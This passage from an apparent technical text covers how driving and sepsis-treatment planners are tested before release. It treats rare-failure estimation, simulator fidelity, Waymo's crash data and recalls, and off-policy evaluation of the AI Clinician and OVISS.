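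$$r_t=\ln p(x_t\mid s_t),\qquad r_{\text{end}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{after a failure}\\ -(\alpha+\beta d) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here x_t is the disturbance at step t, s_t is the simulator's state, and d is the smallest distance between the vehicles. The positive constants α and β penalize runs that end without a failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. A collision that takes three disturbances, each with probability 0.1, scores −6.9. A collision that takes one disturbance with probability 0.0001 is ten times less likely and scores −9.2.

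A tree search such as UCT can solve this MDP, so the tester may use the same kind of program as the planner under test, with the same weaknesses. If a crash requires a long series of disturbances, and the cars seem to be in less danger until the last disturbance, the search has the same problem as on the D-chain. A search that finds no failure therefore does not provide an estimate of the failure rate, however long it runs.

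Finding many failures doesn't give that number either. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare tests on selected dangerous scenarios with ordinary driving, where situations occur at their real frequency. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which many bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. (Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such bugs at about a third, while the 2025 paper puts it at over 60 percent.) Suppose a stress test finds ten such bugs and ordinary driving finds one that causes a failure every five years. Fixing the ten would prevent one failure in 500 years, while fixing the other would prevent 100 in the same period.

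Scenario tests can still give an overall failure rate if testers know how often each kind of scenario occurs. Suppose wet nights make up 1 percent of crossings and the car fails in 2 percent of them, while it fails in 0.01 percent of the rest. The overall rate is then

$$0.01\times0.02+0.99\times0.0001\approx0.0003.$$

Testing every type of scenario once would cover them all but leave this rate unknown. The 2025 paper argues that testers therefore cannot use coverage targets to decide when to stop, and that neither kind of testing always improves safety more.

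### Estimating a rare failure

To estimate a failure probability p by ordinary sampling, testers run the system n times and divide the number of failures by n. When p is small, the standard error relative to p is about 1/√(np), so a relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures. For a probability of one in a million, that means 100 million test runs. At one second each, they would take about three years on one processor, or 28 hours on a thousand. Showing only that the probability is below one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure.

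Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards, as it does for particles in a belief. The testers draw scenarios from a proposal distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and they weight each failure by p(x)/q(x):

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the car collides only when another driver fails to slow, a parked van blocks the view and the road is icy. If these conditions are independent and each has probability 0.01, a collision has probability one in a million. The testers raise each probability to one half, so about one run in eight ends in a collision. To correct for this, they give each collision a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. The expected weight per run is an eighth of that, which equals the original probability of one in a million. Estimating this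 probability with a relative error of 10 percent now takes about 700 runs instead of 100 million.

Suppose the car also hits cyclists who ride on the wrong side of the road, with a probability of 4 in a million, which brings the true failure rate to 5 in a million. The testers do not know about this fault and leave cyclists at their natural frequency. In 99.7 percent of such tests, none of the 700 runs includes one of these collisions, and the testers report a failure rate of 1 in a million with an apparent error of 10 percent. If one of these collisions did appear, in a run with none of the other three hazards, its weight of 7.8 would raise the estimate to about 1 in 90.

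The estimate is correct on average over infinitely many repetitions, but almost every single test gives the wrong answer. A small reported error therefore doesn't show that the proposal covers every way the system can fail. Testers can bound the rate of failures it misses by adding ordinary runs. If 750,000 of these runs produce no failure outside the known type, the zero-failure rule puts the rate of all other failures below 4 in a million. The test then grows from 700 runs to about 750,700, because importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed for the known failures only.

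Splitting reaches rare failures in stages without changing any probabilities. The testers might record every run in which the gap between the cars falls below 20 metres, restart many copies from those moments, record which of them fall below 10 metres, and so on until a collision. If there are six stages and a tenth of the runs pass each one, the collision probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Under ideal conditions, about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, give a relative error of 10 percent. The simulator must save and restart situations, with enough randomness left after the restart for the copies to differ. Splitting works badly for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, because the gap goes from safe to zero without passing through the stages.

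The best-known large driving study of this kind is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which Feng and co-authors published in *Nature* in 2023. They used records of ordinary driving to train simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres when doing so would test the car most. Most moments in traffic involve no danger, and a network learns little about crashes from them, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments together. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing and that the estimated rates were unbiased.

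If that speed-up applied to Kalra and Paddock's problem, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. However, the estimate is unbiased only relative to the traffic model. If real drivers do something that drivers in the model never do, the estimate will omit it, regardless of the weighting or training.

### When a test simulator can be believed

The most direct check is to compare the simulator with records from the road. Suppose it predicts that the car will brake hard in 1 crossing out of 1,000, and the car brakes hard 35 times in 20,000 real crossings instead of the expected 20. Chance alone would produce an excess this large less than once in 500 comparisons, so the simulator is probably wrong about something. Developers can compare speeds, gaps between cars and sensor errors in the same way.

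This check works only for events common enough to measure on the road. Directly confirming a simulated collision rate of one in a million would take millions of real crossings, which the simulator was meant to replace. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still lacks rigorous ways to measure a simulator's fidelity and turn it into a statement about risk. They offer a first formal measure, which compares risk estimates from synthetic data with those from real data.

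Even a small chance that the simulator is wrong can matter more than the failure rate it reports. Suppose it reports a rate of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that it omits something important and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. That chance adds 10 in a million to the expected rate, ten times the simulated figure. Checking what the simulator leaves out would then be far more useful than reducing the sampling error.

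Other road users are especially hard to simulate because they react to the car. The simplest method replays recorded traffic, so the other drivers don't respond to what the planner does. If the planner brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may hit it in the simulation when a real driver would have slowed. If the planner edges forward, no recorded driver will yield. Driver models that react avoid this problem, but a model that yields too readily makes an aggressive planner look safe.

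Data from real driving are hard to interpret for the same reason. Salako and Muhammad explain that if a safety monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, the record does not show whether the car needed to brake. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened if the car had not braked, including how other road users would have responded, so the answer depends on their model.

The most serious mistake is to use the same traffic model for planning and testing. Suppose again that the planner's model sets the probability that another driver fails to yield at 0.0005, when the true probability is 0.002. A simulator that uses the same model produces about 50 collisions in 100,000 crossings. This is below the break-even rate, so the car passes, and more runs only make the result look more certain. On the road, the same number of crossings would produce about 200 collisions. A simulator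 with the correct rate would almost certainly reveal the error in only 3,000 crossings, because the chance of no collision would be 1 in 400.

Separate teams and separate records reduce this risk, for example by building the test simulator from traffic in cities that the planner's designers never used. The planner's model and the simulator can still share an assumption that everyone in the field makes. The planner must also do the same amount of computation in the test as on the road. If the search stops after a fixed time and the test computer is ten times faster, a planner that completes 1,000 iterations in the car completes 10,000 in the test. With a correct model and a chance of 0.002, this lowers the probability of wrongly pulling out from 0.135 to 0.005, so the test understates how often the planner in the car would make this error.

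Testers can also vary the simulator's assumptions until the car fails. In the example above, the car remains acceptable until the chance of a driver not yielding is about double the planner's figure. Reporting that margin is more useful than reporting the collision rate alone, because testers can use road records to check whether a twofold error is plausible. The earlier example had one failure to yield in 2,000 recorded encounters, which put the 95 percent upper limit at nearly five times the estimate, so testers could not rule out a twofold error from those records.

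## What must a driving planner show before release, and how has it done on the road?

Simulations and road tests are part of a longer process for deciding whether a driverless car may carry passengers. Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States and publishes a lot of data about it. According to that data, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets. But in November 2026 federal regulators opened a new inquiry into Waymo's cars, and two days after the inquiry was announced, California banned the cars from its freeways.

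### What companies have disclosed about their planners

Most companies do not publish their planners. Tesla gave one of the few public accounts of tree search at an event in 2021, where it showed a planner finding a path through a car park. A standard search guided only by distance to the goal examined almost 400,000 positions, while MCTS guided by a neural network examined fewer than 300. But Tesla said in 2024 that a neural network had replaced most of the hand-written driving code in its customers' cars, so the 2021 account may no longer describe them. Waymo has described a large learned model that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car, with a separate layer that checks those paths. It has not said whether the car searches a tree of futures or keeps a belief in the POMDP sense. The golf cart that ran DESPOT was a research vehicle.

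Manufacturers sometimes give more detail in the forms they file when they recall vehicles, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its red lights were still flashing. The software included features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. These features did not cause the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that release, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

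A change to the planning model exposed a flaw in the objective, which ranked clearing the way above staying still for children. Testing the new predictions alone could have shown better accuracy without revealing the flaw.

Crash records reflect the performance of the whole system, including sensors, brakes and the remote staff who advise the cars. They are not evidence that a search found the best action, and they can't refute a convergence theorem.

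### The steps before release

Engineers first define the operating domain: the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the car may drive itself. Every later test has to cover this domain. For a search-based planner, the domain also determines how many road users each iteration has to simulate, and so how many iterations fit into the decision time.

The next step is hazard analysis. The international standard ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed sensor, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The junction planner that pulled out after sampling no collision in 1,000 iterations would fall under ISO 21448, because every part of it worked as designed. Under ISO 21448, developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they have been identified, then try to shrink both hazardous groups. The unidentified hazardous scenarios are harder to reduce because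 nobody can list them.

The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough for its domain. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what such an argument should address. It sets no pass mark or minimum mileage, but it requires developers to choose measurements that would show, after release, that one of the argument's assumptions was false. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could support the part of the argument about following distances.

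Simulation covers the most situations, and a closed track tests a few of them with real brakes, tyres and sensors. There are too few track runs to estimate a failure rate. Developers use them mainly to stage dangerous scenes safely and to check the simulator's physics.

After that, the car drives on public roads with a trained operator who can take over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million such miles. That distance was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but severe collisions are much rarer. Some of the collisions are simulated. In these cases an operator took over, and engineers then worked out what the car would have done alone.

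The company must then decide whether the results are good enough. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo conceded that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to compare automated driving systems with human drivers. It chose to compare its cars with a normally safe driver, because doing better than people driving at their worst would prove little.

The company next starts a limited driverless service, then expands it by area or type of road. Each expansion changes the operating domain, so some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director said at the time that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds, and that construction and police activity can differ from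 those on city streets. Within a year, construction and police activity had both caused failures. Waymo had identified these hazards, but its tests had not shown that the cars could handle them.

### What the law requires in late 2026

US federal law does not require anyone to approve a driving planner before release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how a computer should drive. NHTSA acts mainly after release. A standing order from 2021 requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls. A recall of a driverless taxi is usually a software update, which may not require taking the cars out of service.

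California requires companies to get permission before they test or deploy self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service. When the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, Waymo still needed the commission's approval to open in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operation and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations.

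The European Union approves vehicle types before sale. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires an authority to examine the manufacturer's safety management, documents and test results, and to run tests of its own. As adopted, it allows up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and member states decide where those vehicles may operate. It sets an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Under the zero-failure rule, showing from driving alone that a vehicle meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo has driven.

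UN Regulation 157 covers a narrower system, which keeps a car in its lane on a motorway at up to 130 km/h with a driver ready to take over. The EU and many other countries apply the regulation, but the United States does not. The rules define which sudden cut-ins a careful and competent human could avoid, and the system must avoid those too. UN members scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, built around a safety case and monitoring after release. On the usual timetable, it would not apply before early 2027.

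### From 56.7 million miles to 271 million

The main peer-reviewed evidence is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and built a human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched for vehicle type, road type and location. They divided the crashes into eleven types.

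The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo had 96 percent fewer of these collisions that caused an injury (95 percent interval, 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed (76 to 98 percent). The reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also statistically significant, and no crash type was significantly more common than in the benchmark.

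Waymo updates the comparison on its safety page, which now covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The reduction in the first row is based on very few crashes. The page gives 55 fewer crashes than the benchmark, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

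Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. It had 88 of these where the benchmark predicts 169, a smaller reduction than at intersections, where it had 15 against a predicted 404. The other driver probably caused most of the front-to-rear crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal reports from all driverless operators with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two were equally common.

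### Objections and replies

Everyone who wrote the peer-reviewed paper works for Waymo. The company replies that the crash reports are public and that anyone can download its mileage data and repeat the calculation. That mileage data still comes from Waymo, though. In a similar 2026 analysis cited by Jang, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but that its crash rate per mile is falling.

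The benchmark is a more serious problem, because it includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that the comparison is meant to measure the effect on existing traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims allow a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily-injury claims were 92 percent below those of all drivers and 90 percent below those of people in recent cars with modern safety features. This suggests that older cars in the benchmark explain little of the gap. The study, a collaboration between Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, does not separate out sober or attentive drivers.

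The benchmark also varies between cities. The human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Both rates are adjusted for the streets where Waymo drives most and for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police.

Another difficulty is that driverless taxis often travel with nobody inside who could be hurt. In Jang's sample, 44 percent of driverless crashes with a person in the car injured somebody, compared with 14 percent of those with an empty car. Jang attributes about 42 percent of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes to empty cars. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone, inside or outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount.

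A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter for injury crashes:

| Change to the comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Every Waymo car occupied, using Jang's injury shares | 72% |
| Phoenix's human rate applied to every city | 66% |
| All three changes | 21% |

The last two rows are too harsh, since Phoenix's streets are much less crowded than San Francisco's. The third row is crude, because trips with passengers follow different routes and happen at different times of day than trips without them. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but only several large errors in the same direction would remove it.

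Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even with no deaths over that distance, confidence that the cars have a lower death rate would fall just short of 95 percent.

The comparison also leaves out problems other than crashes, such as a car blocking a fire engine or driving past a school bus.

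### School buses

Waymo dates the first known school bus event with the new software to 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the cause in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then the company knew of 12 police citations. On 2 December it decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The Robot Report notes that five of the 19 came after Waymo told the district that software updates would solve the problem.

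On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query (an investigation into whether a remedy worked) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026.

The lack of citations is encouraging, but American schools close for much of the summer, so the period included fewer school bus encounters than one of the same length during the school year. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, so some violations may have gone uncited.

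In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been more cautious before the child appeared, given the school and the time of day. Crash-avoidance tests can miss whether a planner slows down where a child might appear, and Waymo's comparison covers only reactions after the child appeared.

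### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated them in June and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

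Closed-lane incidents recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes three cars that entered a construction zone on 5 November and another that tried the next day to get past police vehicles holding back traffic.

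California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for incidents in May. The ban remains until Waymo shows that its new corrections work. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets, and pointed out that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries.

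On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars driving into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for this, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. The other concerns police officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and its view of the officer was then briefly blocked. A planner that keeps a belief about hidden facts should still assign a high probability to the officer being there when its view is blocked. Waymo completed the update for this problem on 6 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company calling the two recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology.

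NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. As with the school buses, the car detected the hazard but then chose the wrong action.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power failure darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. The company suspended its service. It later said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had passed through more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes send requests for remote workers to confirm what they detect, and the blackout produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

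Testing one car at a time would not reveal this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each meet a dark signal every five minutes and ask for help at one in ten. That makes 16 requests a minute. If ten workers each answer one request a minute, the queue grows by six cars every minute, even though each car behaves as it did in testing.

### How a low crash rate and repeated failures can both be true

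Like KataGo's win rate, an injury rate weights each situation by how often it occurs. For situation i, let w be the number of times it occurs per million miles, f the chance that the car handles it wrongly, and h the chance that the mistake injures someone. The total is then

$$\text{injury crashes per million miles}=\sum_i w_i\,f_i\,h_i.$$

Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 4,000, and the fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, w is about 1,000. Suppose the cars pass one bus in 1,000 illegally and one such violation in 1,000 injures a child. School buses then contribute 0.001 to a total of 0.67. If an update made the cars ten times more likely to pass a bus illegally, the total would rise only to about 0.68. Nobody would notice that rise in the crash data, even though violations would go from four a week to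 40.

The lack of injuries so far does not show that h is small. Austin and Atlanta schools together recorded 25 violations. If none led to a collision, the zero-failure rule excludes only a collision chance above 11 percent per violation.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so its 82 percent reduction is not evidence about freeways. Between 1 October and 9 November, there were 11 incidents of Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so that is about one incident per 260,000 trips. But most trips never meet a closed freeway lane, so the chance of a car entering one when it does meet one could be far higher.

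Human mistakes are also scattered among millions of drivers, while every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one Waymo car misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to do the same. That may be why seven did so in one day. A correct update also improves every car at once.

Regulators and researchers would learn more from failures per encounter than from failures per mile. They would need to count how many stopped school buses, closed lanes and hand signals the cars encounter, and how many they handle wrongly, before and after each update. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so the same count for them would show whether the cars are worse than people in these situations or whether the cars' violations are just easier to detect.

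### Cruise and the other operators

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, competed with Waymo in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared both services with human ride-hailing drivers, using about 1 million driverless miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, so good results with a safety driver did not guarantee good results without one. These distances are too short to compare rates of severe crashes.

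On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the vehicle over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most crashes, but here it injured her further. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

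Outsiders cannot yet make the same comparison for most other companies, because few publish their mileage. Jang's method needs no mileage and covers every operator that files reports. Without the largest operator, the ratio of striking to being struck in rear-end collisions is 0.14, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0.45. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

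## What must a treatment planner show before it reaches patients, and how has it done?

A treatment planner recommends drugs or doses as a patient's condition changes. Several such programs advise on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In hospital records, their recommendations have looked better than doctors' choices, but nobody appears to have shown in a randomised trial that following those recommendations saves lives. Automated insulin pumps, which also predict and plan, have passed randomised trials and are in everyday use.

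### Why treatment is hard to plan

No formula gives the effect of a drug on a patient in septic shock in a way comparable to calculating a car's braking distance from its speed and brakes. Developers usually build the planning model by counting what happened to earlier patients, so it is least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave. A patient may also die weeks after dozens of dosing decisions, and the record does not show which of them affected the outcome.

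Developers can reward the planner for a result that appears sooner, such as higher blood pressure, but the planner may then raise it with doses that harm the patient in other ways.

The hardest problem is that doctors act on things they never write down. In this invented example, 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look worse to the doctor at the bedside:

| Patients | Share given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
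|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who look worse | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 500 who do not | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| All 1,000, as recorded | 50% | 25% | 16% |

If doctors give a drug mostly to sicker patients, the patients who get it can die more often than those who don't, even when the drug lowers the death rate among both sicker and healthier patients. A planner that learned from records of these patients would withhold the drug. This problem is called confounding, and more records of the same kind would not correct it.

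### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

Trying an unproven policy on patients could hurt them, so researchers first use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would do from records of decisions made under another. The usual method gives patient i a weight and then takes a weighted average of the rewards:

$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doc}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

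Here G_i is the patient's total reward, H is the number of decisions, and each π is the probability that the new policy or the doctors would choose the recorded treatment a_t in state s_t. Testers use the same method, importance sampling, for rare failures. They know the probabilities exactly because they choose how often to sample each hazard, but analysts have to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment.

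If the new policy always picks a single treatment, any record that departs from it even once gets a weight of zero. If the doctors' choice matches the policy 70 percent of the time at each of 10 independent steps, only 0.7^10 of the records, about 2.8 percent, match throughout, or 282 of 10,000 patients. If a fifth of those 282 died, the 95 percent interval for the death rate would run from about 15 to 25 percent, too wide to detect most real improvements. With 18 steps, or three days of decisions made every four hours, about 16 patients would remain.

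The remaining patients may not count equally either. A patient who received a treatment that doctors chose 5 percent of the time in that situation gets 14 times the weight of one whose treatment they chose 70 percent of the time, so a single survival or death can change the estimate substantially.

The method needs two assumptions. The first, overlap, is that doctors sometimes made each choice the new policy would make in the same situation. Analysts can check this by counting how often they did. The second, no hidden confounding, is that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. No calculation on the records alone can confirm this. In the example above, the method would estimate a death rate of 16 percent if nobody got the drug and 25 percent if everybody did, but the true rates are 25 and 17.5 percent.

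### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The researchers described each patient by 48 measurements in four-hour blocks and grouped similar blocks into 750 states. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 actions. The reward was 100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.

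The AI Clinician's developers estimated the transition probabilities by counting what happened to patients at one Boston hospital, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. They then solved the MDP by policy iteration, which calculates the value of a policy in every state, switches to better actions, and repeats until the policy stops changing. This produces a table of actions, so the AI Clinician, like ACAS X, looks up its answer and does no tree search at the bedside.

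The team built 500 versions, picked the one with the highest lower confidence limit in off-policy evaluation, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Under the AI policy, patients would have received vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of 17 percent, and less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

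If we ignore discounting, a value of v corresponds to a death rate of (100 − v)/200, so those values imply death rates of 22 percent for the doctors and 8 percent for the AI policy. Including the discount would make the second figure lower. Trials of sepsis treatments rarely find a reduction close to two thirds, so an estimate this good is a reason to suspect the method. Testing in new hospitals removes the advantage gained by picking the best of 500 versions, but doctors there may have the same unrecorded reasons for their choices.

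Jeter and co-authors (2019) objected, among other things, that nobody had shown how well the AI Clinician's transition model fitted real patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describing 2.5 million simulated patient histories in which 22.47 percent of patients died, against 22.5 percent in the data. But those simulated patients received the treatments that doctors usually chose, so the close match is weak evidence about the AI policy, which treats patients differently.

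Jeter and co-authors also found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the evaluation of such a policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They added that the same bias cannot explain the AI policy's score, because that policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. Their explanation of the no-drug policy's score is probably right, but it confirms that the method can rank a policy nobody would use above ordinary care. The AI policy's score could still be biased in another way.

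*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a further concern, that such programs may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, since common treatments have reliably poor results in these patients and a rare treatment may look better because it did well by luck. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they allowed only fairly frequent treatments, and that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, 5 percent or fewer had received it.

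The critics' experiments were also limited. They used a different model and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so they did not reproduce the original system. Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician should not yet be used to treat patients, and the reply calls it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

Timing errors are another risk. If a record averages blood pressure from 8 a.m. to noon and a nurse starts a drug at 9, the "state" already includes the drug's effect. In Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research*, Shengpu Tang of Emory University said that a misaligned timeline affects most reinforcement-learning papers on sepsis from the past decade, including his own team's. The AI Clinician also used some laboratory results as of the time the samples were taken, before doctors could have seen them.

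The randomised trial ARISE FLUIDS has since tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, but not the program itself. Emergency patients with septic shock received either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. The average difference in days alive and out of hospital by day 90 was zero, with a 95 percent interval of 2.7 days either way. Survival was also similar, as MRINZ reports in *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*. Fluid on the lungs was less common in the group given less fluid and earlier vasopressors, at 0.6 percent compared with 5.0 percent. Changing average doses in the direction the AI Clinician recommends did not save lives in this trial, but the program might still help by choosing which patients need which treatment.

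### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

The OVISS study asks a narrower question, and its methods are stronger. Patients in septic shock usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second one, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a program to decide each hour whether to start it. They used records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. They then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals:

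| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Off-policy evaluation favoured the rule. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when care agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent interval 0.73 to 0.91).

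This association in past records does not show that following the rule would save more patients, because the patients whose care happened to match it may have differed in other ways. For example, the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon surgeons dealt with it, and a team that is quick with one treatment may be quick with others.

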